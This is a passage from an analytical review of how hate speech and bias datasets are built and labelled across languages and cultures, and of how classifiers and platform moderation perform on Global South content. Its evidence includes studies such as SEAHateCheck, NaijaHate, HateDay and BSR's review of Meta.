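If a model wrongly names somebody in 60 of 100 questions, and 45 of those 60 answers fit the stereotype, it scores 0.6 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.30. In English, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.293 on the new templates but only 0.106 on the adapted ones. The two sets cover different subjects, so the comparison isn't exact, but a team that had only adapted BBQ might have thought the model much less biased.

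English remained part of the process despite local control. Gomes and colleagues wrote all their templates in English, and a language model translated them into Bangla. When the English and Bangla annotators disagreed about whether to keep a template, the English annotators' judgement was final.

Few teams describe their choices in this much detail. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* found that 58% of the papers it reviewed used at least some adapted material. For only 36% of all the tests in those papers did the builders explicitly explain how they dealt with cultural differences. Another 52% involved local people or experts in some way, but the builders did not record what problems these people found.

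### Local people as editors

Local people can correct machine drafts instead of writing everything themselves. *SEAHateCheck* describes a project that did this for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The project started with 655 English templates for hate speech tests, such as a threat with a blank for the name of a group. Language models translated the templates, and two native speakers per language edited the translations or wrote their own.

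Local experts in sociology and linguistics chose the protected groups after consulting each country's laws. They added people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers in Thailand. Other experts listed common local slurs. The templates then produced 31,172 sentences, and 12 native speakers, three per language, checked 16,415 of them.

About 5% of the checked sentences were nonsensical because of translation errors or cultural mismatches. In the Hindi study, about 30% were unsuitable, so editing by native speakers probably helped.

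The team kept 13,579 sentences, or 83%. Agreement was high (kappa = 0.85), partly because every template is supposed to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless.

The team kept a sentence only if all three annotators gave it the same label and that label matched the template's. If three Vietnamese annotators thought a supposedly hateful sentence was harmless, the team removed it instead of relabelling it. The final set therefore omits the cases in which local annotators disagreed with the original test.

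The English templates also missed everyday expressions, such as the Indonesian insult *bajingan*. To add more of these, the team had a language model write another 19,802 sentences, using the approved ones as examples. Native speakers checked only 400 of the new sentences. This saved a lot of work, but about 98% of the more colloquial sentences entered the dataset without a local person checking them individually.

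### Questions made from Wikipedia

Karmim and colleagues, who warn against outsourcing, built most of their own dataset automatically. Their program started from Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile" and collected the articles and subcategories below them. A sociologist removed irrelevant categories, leaving about 154,000 articles. The team labelled 500 articles by hand for cultural relevance, then trained a model to filter the rest.

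The sociologist compared questions based on different definitions of culture and chose the most suitable approach. A language model then wrote a question, the correct answer and the wrong options from each remaining article. The team checked 100 answers against the source articles and found no invented facts. The test, LatamQA, has 23,499 multiple-choice questions about 20 countries, far more than a few local annotators could have written.

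These questions test cultural knowledge, which is different from recognising prejudice. One is about which social group Chileans disparage with the word *flaite*. The answer describes them as lower-class people who are "socially inadapted and aggressive". A model can get this right and still use *flaite* as an insult, or fail to recognise the insult in a post. None of the questions covers whether the description is fair, which an annotator of a bias dataset would have to decide.

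Knowledge may still be necessary for good labelling, since a model that has never encountered the word *flaite* is unlikely to flag it. The models that Karmim and colleagues tested did better on questions about Spain than on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. A small Llama model scored 76.0% on Spain and 69.2% on Latin America, while the largest Mistral model scored 87.6% and 85.4%. The two sets contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the gap. If the gap does reflect knowledge, it suggests that a model's fluency in Spanish is a poor guide to how much it knows about a country such as Peru.

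Wikipedia articles also can't replace residents' accounts of undocumented prejudice. The team suggests involving people directly in future versions.

### Language models as annotators

Labelling the text with a language model would remove the need to recruit annotators. Ferrara (2026) tried this in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, using Singaporean social media comments in English, Chinese and Malay. About 1.76 million comments mentioned one of 11 groups, such as migrant workers or Muslims, which was far too many for people to label.

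Eight open models first labelled 211 difficult comments that already had human labels. The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached a kappa of only 0.42. The models also differed greatly in how readily they labelled comments hateful. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. For example, if a model finds 84 of 100 hateful comments and 43% of its flags are right, it must have flagged 84 / 0.43 ≈ 195 comments.

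| Model | Hateful comments found | Flags that were right | Flags per 100 hateful comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 84% | 43% | 195 |
| Phi-4 | 62% | 63% | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36% | 61% | 59 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 25% | 70% | 36 |

A researcher using Gemma would report about five times as much hate in the same comments as one using Mistral. Phi-4 gets the total almost exactly right, but only because the 38 hateful comments it misses nearly balance the 36 harmless ones it flags. Ferrara concludes that absolute rates of hate depend too much on the model to be meaningful and reports mainly comparisons, such as which groups people attack in each language. These comparisons are safer, but they could also mislead if a model misses more hatred in Malay than in English.

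On a separate sample of 89 more typical comments, Phi-4 did much better, with an overall kappa of 0.91:

| Model | English | Chinese | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The Qwen2.5 scores are weak evidence for Ferrara's inference that English-centred models get worse in other languages. The Chinese company Alibaba makes Qwen, so it is an odd example of an English-centred model, and the DeepSeek model did best in Malay. With 89 comments spread over three languages, a few labels could change any of these scores considerably. The labelling also relied on machine translations into English, so some of the mistakes may have come from the translation.

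All eight models are also much weaker than the best ones available now, so their scores are a poor guide to how accurately a current model would label Malay or Hausa. But a more capable model does not necessarily label text as local annotators would, and prompting it to do so may not be enough. In the five-country experiment, GPT-4 matched Singaporean labels no better when the prompt specified Singapore.

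A team could use several models and keep the majority label, but this would not remove mistakes that the models share. Kumar found that different models' stereotype scores on the same translated items were moderately correlated (0.50 to 0.58). This suggests that models may also misread the same posts, although stereotype scores are not hate speech labels.

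## Effects on classifiers and content moderation

The fourth premise is that relying on Northern text, rules or annotators harms the people the text is about. Cui and colleagues describe how this could happen. If annotators often mistake friendly African American English for abuse, a classifier trained on their labels will wrongly flag more posts by Black users, and a platform that relies on the classifier will delete those posts.

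To show that the same thing happens in Hausa or Tamil, researchers would have to trace annotators' mistakes to a classifier, and from there to deleted posts or hate speech left online. Each of the available studies covers only part of this process. They show that classifiers often fail on posts unlike their training data and that platforms make serious mistakes in languages of the Global South, but seldom that the annotators' location caused these problems.

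### Classifiers and translated posts

Cui and colleagues cite an experiment on classifiers trained on American English. They say that on translated Korean and Arabic posts, the classifiers' F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, fell by up to 42%, and the classifiers missed four times as many hateful posts. They attribute this to annotation bias, but the original experiment's figures are different, and its design can't support that explanation.

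Lee, Jung and Oh (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers are Culturally Insensitive*, trained separate classifiers on Korean, English and Arabic posts. They used Google's software to translate each language's test posts into the other two, then ran all three classifiers on them.

F1 combines precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are right, with recall, the share of hateful posts that it finds:

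F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 318 in every 1,000 Korean test comments were hateful. The Arabic classifier would find 29 of these and wrongly flag 14 harmless ones, giving a precision of 29/43 ≈ 0.67, a recall of 29/318 ≈ 0.09 and an F1 of about 0.16. The published score is 0.49, apparently because it averages this F1 with the F1 for recognising harmless comments, which is about 0.82.

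| Original language of posts | Classifier | F1 | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Korean | 0.81 | 32% | 8% |
| Korean | English | 0.59 | 76% | 4% |
| Korean | Arabic | 0.49 | 91% | 2% |
| English | English | 0.87 | 18% | 9% |
| English | Korean | 0.56 | 77% | 5% |
| English | Arabic | 0.45 | 91% | 2% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.81 | 39% | 3% |
| Arabic | English | 0.60 | 83% | 2% |
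| Arabic | Korean | 0.56 | 90% | 1% |

Classifiers trained in another language had F1 scores 26% to 48% lower than the classifier trained in the posts' own language, and they missed roughly two to five times as many hateful posts. The English classifier had the smallest losses, 26% on Arabic posts and 27% on Korean ones, and the Arabic classifier had the largest, on English posts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that classifiers trained on American data do especially badly on posts in other languages.

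The datasets differed in more than their labels. In a sample the team inspected, only about 70% of the translations properly conveyed the original meaning. The share of hateful posts also varied, from 11% of the Arabic test set to 41% of the English one. If the shares were similar in the training sets, the Arabic classifier was trained mostly on posts that weren't hateful, which would make it less likely to flag any post.

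The datasets also differed in which groups the hateful posts attacked. The English classifier missed 32% of Korean comments attacking Black people, close to the Korean classifier's 27%. But the Korean classifier missed only 18% of comments attacking Chinese people and 34% of those attacking Korean Chinese people, while the English classifier missed more than 85% of each. Americans rarely attack Korean Chinese people online, so the annotators of the English posts had few such attacks to label.

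A Korean comment tells people who insist on gender equality to accept conscription for women. Korean annotators labelled it as hate, but the English classifier did not flag the translation. This may reflect different standards. South Korea conscripts only men, so a Korean reader may recognise a jibe at feminists that an outsider would take for a policy proposal. The classifier's mistake could also come from the translation or from a lack of similar posts in its training data.

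The five-country experiment better isolates the effect of the labels, because people in every country labelled the same English posts. Lee and colleagues trained models on each country's labels and compared their predictions. South Africans often call their country the rainbow nation, and one post from there reads "Wow. Rainbow turned completely black". Only the South African panel labelled it as hate, and only the model trained on that panel's labels flagged it. Since the models learned from the same posts, their predictions probably differed because of the labels.

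The models did not always match their own country's panel, though. Those trained on Singaporean and South African labels flagged a British post asking how many immigrants would go home, although neither panel had considered it hateful. A few examples can't show how often a change of country would affect moderation. Researchers could use this design to find out for Hausa or Hindi by having residents and emigrants label the same training posts and comparing the resulting classifiers.

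### Training on one language and testing on another

Translation is unnecessary if a model already handles several languages. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) used public hate speech datasets in 14 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, English, Hindi, Indonesian, Korean and Persian. They trained a separate copy of Meta's open model Llama 3 on each language and tested every copy on all 14.

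The researchers limited each training set to about 9,000 posts, half of them hateful, so that English would not have an advantage from its larger dataset. Some languages had fewer posts, and Persian had only 2,060. The table shows some of the 196 F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training language | Test language | Score | Score when trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 |
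| Urdu | Bengali | 79 | 79 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79 | 80 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 |
| Arabic | Urdu | 70 | 85 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 |
| Turkish | Arabic | 58 | 91 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 | 91 |

Models usually did best in the language they were trained on, but Urdu data worked as well for Hindi as Hindi data did. Text and labels from another country are therefore sometimes an adequate substitute for local ones.

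Bokaei and colleagues then examined which factors predicted successful transfer between languages. They used rank correlations, which equal 1 when ranking the language pairs by a factor gives the same order as ranking them by how well they transferred. Similarity in linguistic structure had the strongest correlation (0.46), followed by overlap in the years when the posts were collected (0.35). Difference in dataset size had a weak negative correlation (−0.19). Linguistic similarity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks (0.46² ≈ 0.21), and it can't explain why Indonesian data worked so well for Persian, an unrelated language.

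Bokaei and colleagues suspect that shared culture explains some of the rest, though they base this on reading examples by hand and did not measure it. Models could detect open slurs and death threats even across distant languages, but they often missed remarks that depend on history. A model trained on Spanish missed a Chinese comment that "the Yang family" had ruined an emperor's reputation, which they read as an attack on women. A model trained on Korean did much better on such comments.

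Combining data from many countries lowered performance in some languages. When the team trained one model on equal amounts of data from all 14, it scored 13 points lower in Persian and 15 points lower in Malay than models trained on those languages alone, but 3 points higher in German. Training on small groups of languages that transferred well to one another worked better, raising scores for individual languages by about 3 points on average, although the paper's text gives 5.6.

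These results give dataset builders a reason to choose foreign data carefully, but they are little evidence about annotators. Bokaei and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly controlled for annotators' backgrounds and labelling rules. Two datasets may transfer well because their builders defined hate speech in similar ways.

### Ordinary tweets from Nigeria

Most test sets contain a much higher share of hateful posts than social media does, because dataset builders search for them. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets, mostly in English, to find out how detectors would perform on ordinary posts. They recruited four Nigerians, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, and three of them labelled each tweet. Only 49 tweets, or about 0.16%, were hateful.

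The team measured average precision, which shows how well a detector ranks hateful tweets above the rest. For example, if the only two hateful tweets rank first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so average precision is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75%. The best detectors scored between 83% and 90% on the usual kinds of test set but only 34% on the random tweets.

Much of this fall occurs because hateful posts are rare. A hypothetical detector might find 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. In a test set of 1,000 posts, 300 of them hateful, it would make 240 correct flags and 35 wrong ones, so 87% of its flags would be right. In 100,000 random Nigerian tweets, about 160 would be hateful. The same detector would make 128 correct flags and 4,992 wrong ones, so only 2.5% of its flags would be right. This would happen even if every training label were correct.

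Tonneau and colleagues also trained the same model, XLM-T, on four different datasets:

| Training data | Score on suspicious Nigerian tweets | Score on random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|
| American posts | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| Nigerian tweets about a protest movement and an election | 63.7% | 1.9% |
| The team's own, broader Nigerian collection | 84.5% | 22.5% |

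The model trained on the American data performed very badly. It flagged a Hausa greeting meaning "How are you" because one word looks like an American slur for Jews. The American annotators were presumably right to label that slur as hateful in American posts. The model made the mistake because it had learned nothing about Hausa, so having Nigerians label the same American posts would not have prevented it.

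Two of the Nigerian datasets did little better, which suggests that a dataset can be local and still too narrow. For example, a model trained on tweets about herdsmen learns little about hatred of women. The broader collection also had the advantage that the same team labelled its training tweets and the test tweets under the same guidelines, so the model could learn that team's labelling habits. All the scores in the last column are uncertain because the random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets.

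A platform could use a hate speech detector to choose which tweets moderators review. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that if moderators reviewed the 1% of Nigerian tweets rated most likely to be hateful, about 9,200 a day, they would find 60% of all hateful tweets. Reviewing ten times as many would raise this only to 76%.

### One day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *HateDay* (2024). They took random samples of 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and from each of four countries, all posted on 21 September 2022. Three people labelled each sample, following detailed guidelines. Average precision across the detectors was 87.2% on artificial test sentences, 40% on existing hate speech datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

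| Sample | Best detector's average precision |
|---|---|
| India | 42.9% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 34.1% |
| Nigeria | 30.9% |
| German | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% |
| United States | 12.3% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 10.2% |
| English | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 9.1% |
| Turkish | 6.5% |

Tonneau and colleagues emphasise that the five European languages averaged 23.1% and the other three 9.3%. These groups don't correspond to the Global North and South, because most Spanish and Portuguese speakers live in Latin America. English also scored slightly below Arabic, and India and Nigeria scored far above the United States. India's score is probably partly due to its larger share of hateful tweets, 1.7% compared with 0.5% in the American sample, because hateful tweets are easier to find when they are more common.

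The amount of labelled data did not significantly predict a detector's performance. Detectors performed better where researchers had studied the kinds of hatred that people posted (a correlation of 0.76, though from only 12 samples). Political hatred made up as much as 66% of the total in German but receives little attention in research datasets. In India, where 41% of the hatred concerned religion, the datasets matched the tweets more closely. These results support letting local people choose the text and categories, as the builders of the African datasets did when they included politics as a target. The results are weaker evidence about who should assign the labels.

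The Nigerian result suggests that annotation guidelines also affect scores. A detector trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, while Perspective, Google's general toxicity detector, scored 8.6%. Tonneau and colleagues think the gap may be partly because their guidelines drew on those used for the Nigerian training data. If so, a detector can appear more accurate because its training and test data were labelled under similar guidelines.

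The samples also cover only a single day, and the Kenyan one contained only 31 hateful tweets. Platforms have private detectors that may work better, and current models are far more capable than the ones tested. The scores give reason to be wary of standard test sets, but they don't measure how well platforms moderate posts today.

### Moderation in four languages

For *Think Outside the Data*, researchers interviewed 22 people who build language technology or tools for detecting harmful posts in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) and Quechua, an Indigenous language group of the Andes. Twelve worked at universities, and four had worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. All had lived in the Global South, but half were based in North America or Europe when interviewed.

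Several interviewees blamed a lack of money. A former Meta employee said the company's safety team had put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. A Quechua researcher relied on unpaid volunteers, so labelling even part of a dataset took months. One of the Quechua linguists who approached Google about building text collections said the company proposed that they work for free.

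Weak language identification can send posts to the wrong annotators. Software has difficulty distinguishing Tamil-English text from Kannada-English and Telugu-English text, and it confuses Arabic with Persian and Urdu because their scripts overlap. One industry interviewee said that their company had asked Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. Using moderators in the Global South, or even in a country where the language is spoken, therefore does not ensure that they understand the posts they label.

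Interviewees also thought companies knew too little about local norms. A Swahili researcher explained that "dawg" is a friendly word in America but disrespectful in Kenya, and that calling somebody fat can be a compliment in Africa. Perspective missed both differences. Local usage also changes. During the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, people spread hatred with *madoadoa*, which means "spots". By the 2022 election, they were using a phrase from a popular song, which an annotator who left Kenya in 2010 might not recognise.

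The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington, has studied moderation in the same four languages. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results, which draw on interviews and an online survey of 562 frequent social media users. Overall, 41% of survey respondents said a platform had removed or restricted their posts. The share was 58% among Tamil users, about 42% among Quechua users, 41% among Maghrebi Arabic users and 22% among Swahili users.

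These figures show that many users have had posts removed, but not that the platforms were wrong to remove them. Some of the posts may have broken the rules, and Swahili users often gave that as the reason their posts had disappeared. The survey also had no comparison group of English speakers in the Global North, who might have reported just as many removals.

Companies often have people from one country review posts from a whole region, which Elswah and colleagues say leads to many errors. Former moderators of Quechua posts struggled to apply a policy translated from English into Spanish. Some users posted in Quechua because they had found that platforms often left it unmoderated, so abuse in Quechua may also go unnoticed.

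The centre's earlier study, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), looked at the North African dialects in more detail. According to Thakur's summary in *New CDT research report*, the study concluded that inadequate training data and a lack of diversity among the people who build language tools significantly reduce the accuracy of automated moderation.

Interviews like these are useful for learning how a mistake can happen, including inside companies that publish little about their systems, but they can't show how common it is. Interviewees may remember the worst cases, and current employees may avoid criticising their employers. The two projects' findings also agree partly because Mona Elswah worked on both and they cover the same languages, so they are closely related evidence rather than two independent confirmations.

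### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, users accused Facebook and Instagram of suppressing Palestinian posts. Meta then followed a recommendation from its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, and asked Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), an organisation with expertise in human rights, to examine whether it had applied its policies without bias (Meta, 2022). BSR had access to information that outside researchers usually lack.

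BSR worked on the investigation from September 2021 to April 2022. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the moderation, and analysed Arabic and Hebrew cases that human reviewers and automated systems had handled.

BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* found no intentional bias but several kinds of unintentional bias. One was that Meta did not do enough to send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect or region. Meta wrongly removed some posts and penalised some accounts, while leaving up other posts that broke its rules. BSR also highlighted antisemitic content on the platforms.

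The Intercept (2022) quotes BSR's finding that users built up "false" strikes after Meta mistakenly deleted their posts, which made their later posts less visible. A reviewer who misunderstood one Palestinian expression could therefore reduce the audience for everything the user posted afterwards. Meta also had too few Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking staff to handle the sudden increase in posts.

BSR's finding is the clearest evidence that assigning posts to the wrong reviewers can harm users. But living in the Global South is not the same as knowing a particular dialect. A Moroccan reviewer might misunderstand a Palestinian post that a Palestinian in Berlin would read correctly. The finding supports matching posts with reviewers who know the dialect, wherever they live.

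According to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*, an outsourced worker added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags because Meta had classified the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade as a terrorist organisation. This hid the hashtag from search results, although al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques. Somebody with local knowledge would probably have noticed the mistake, but a better-labelled dataset would not have corrected it, because it did not involve dialects or training labels.

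Meta committed to 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and to parts of another four, said it was assessing six, and declined to take further action on one. It added that its response was not an admission that the findings were correct. Meta was still reporting on the work in 2025, in its *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025*. The company would need to publish error rates for each dialect before and after its changes to show that routing had improved.

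An investigation of one crisis also can't show how Meta handles Arabic at other times. Reviewers were unusually busy in May 2021, and many of the posts concerned a conflict in which almost any decision would anger somebody. BSR can establish that posts reached the wrong reviewers. To attribute a share of the harm to those reviewers, it would have had to give the same posts to suitable reviewers and count how often their decisions differed.

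### Labels and other causes

Some moderation errors would remain even if local people labelled every post. One Tamil researcher in *Think Outside the Data* described software that shortens words to their roots before a classifier processes them. It turned a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", so the classifier did not detect the insult.

Models can also learn harmful associations from their training text rather than from annotators' labels. An interviewee who worked at Meta said that models learn to connect "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") with terrorism because Western news articles often use it in that context. Arabic speakers also say it to express everyday joy and sorrow. Local annotators could help by labelling these ordinary uses as harmless.

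Other disagreements are about policy. A Kenyan researcher and colleagues developed a labelling scheme that counts certain "us versus them" messages as ethnic hatred, but Twitter left such posts up. Even excellent labels could have no effect on a platform with a narrower rule. In North Africa, moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to approve images they understood well but considered immodest, because an American company's policy allowed such images.

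A single global policy is easier to check, and company representatives say it helps them resist governments that want to silence critics. TikTok adapts more of its rules to each region, but Elswah and colleagues warn that this can restrict users who challenge local norms that violate their rights. The Tanzanian platform JamiiForums has moderators review posts in their native language and seems to satisfy its users, though it is unclear whether a global company could do the same.

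Annotators' backgrounds seem to matter in some cases. Another Tamil researcher recalled comments such as "you are my sweetheart", which the researcher expected gig workers, who are usually men, to label as harmless. Women who had experienced sexual harassment recognised such comments as part of the harassment. The relevant difference was experience of harassment rather than location, since both groups could live in Chennai.

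Using annotators who live in the country concerned can even make the labels worse if one group dominates the work. *Think Outside the Data* cites a study of the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, which found that moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced the labelling of ethnic hatred. Moderators from minorities had little influence on the platform's policy.

Members of the targeted group can also disagree with one another. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ or female annotators each judged 100 posts containing a slur that some members of their group have reclaimed. Agreement on the annotation questions was very low, between 0.06 and 0.21 on a scale like kappa's. The annotators often could not tell who had written a post or for whom, so even perfect knowledge of the slur would not have been enough to decide the label. A moderator in Kano who sees only *aboki* and a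 stranger's user name has the same problem.
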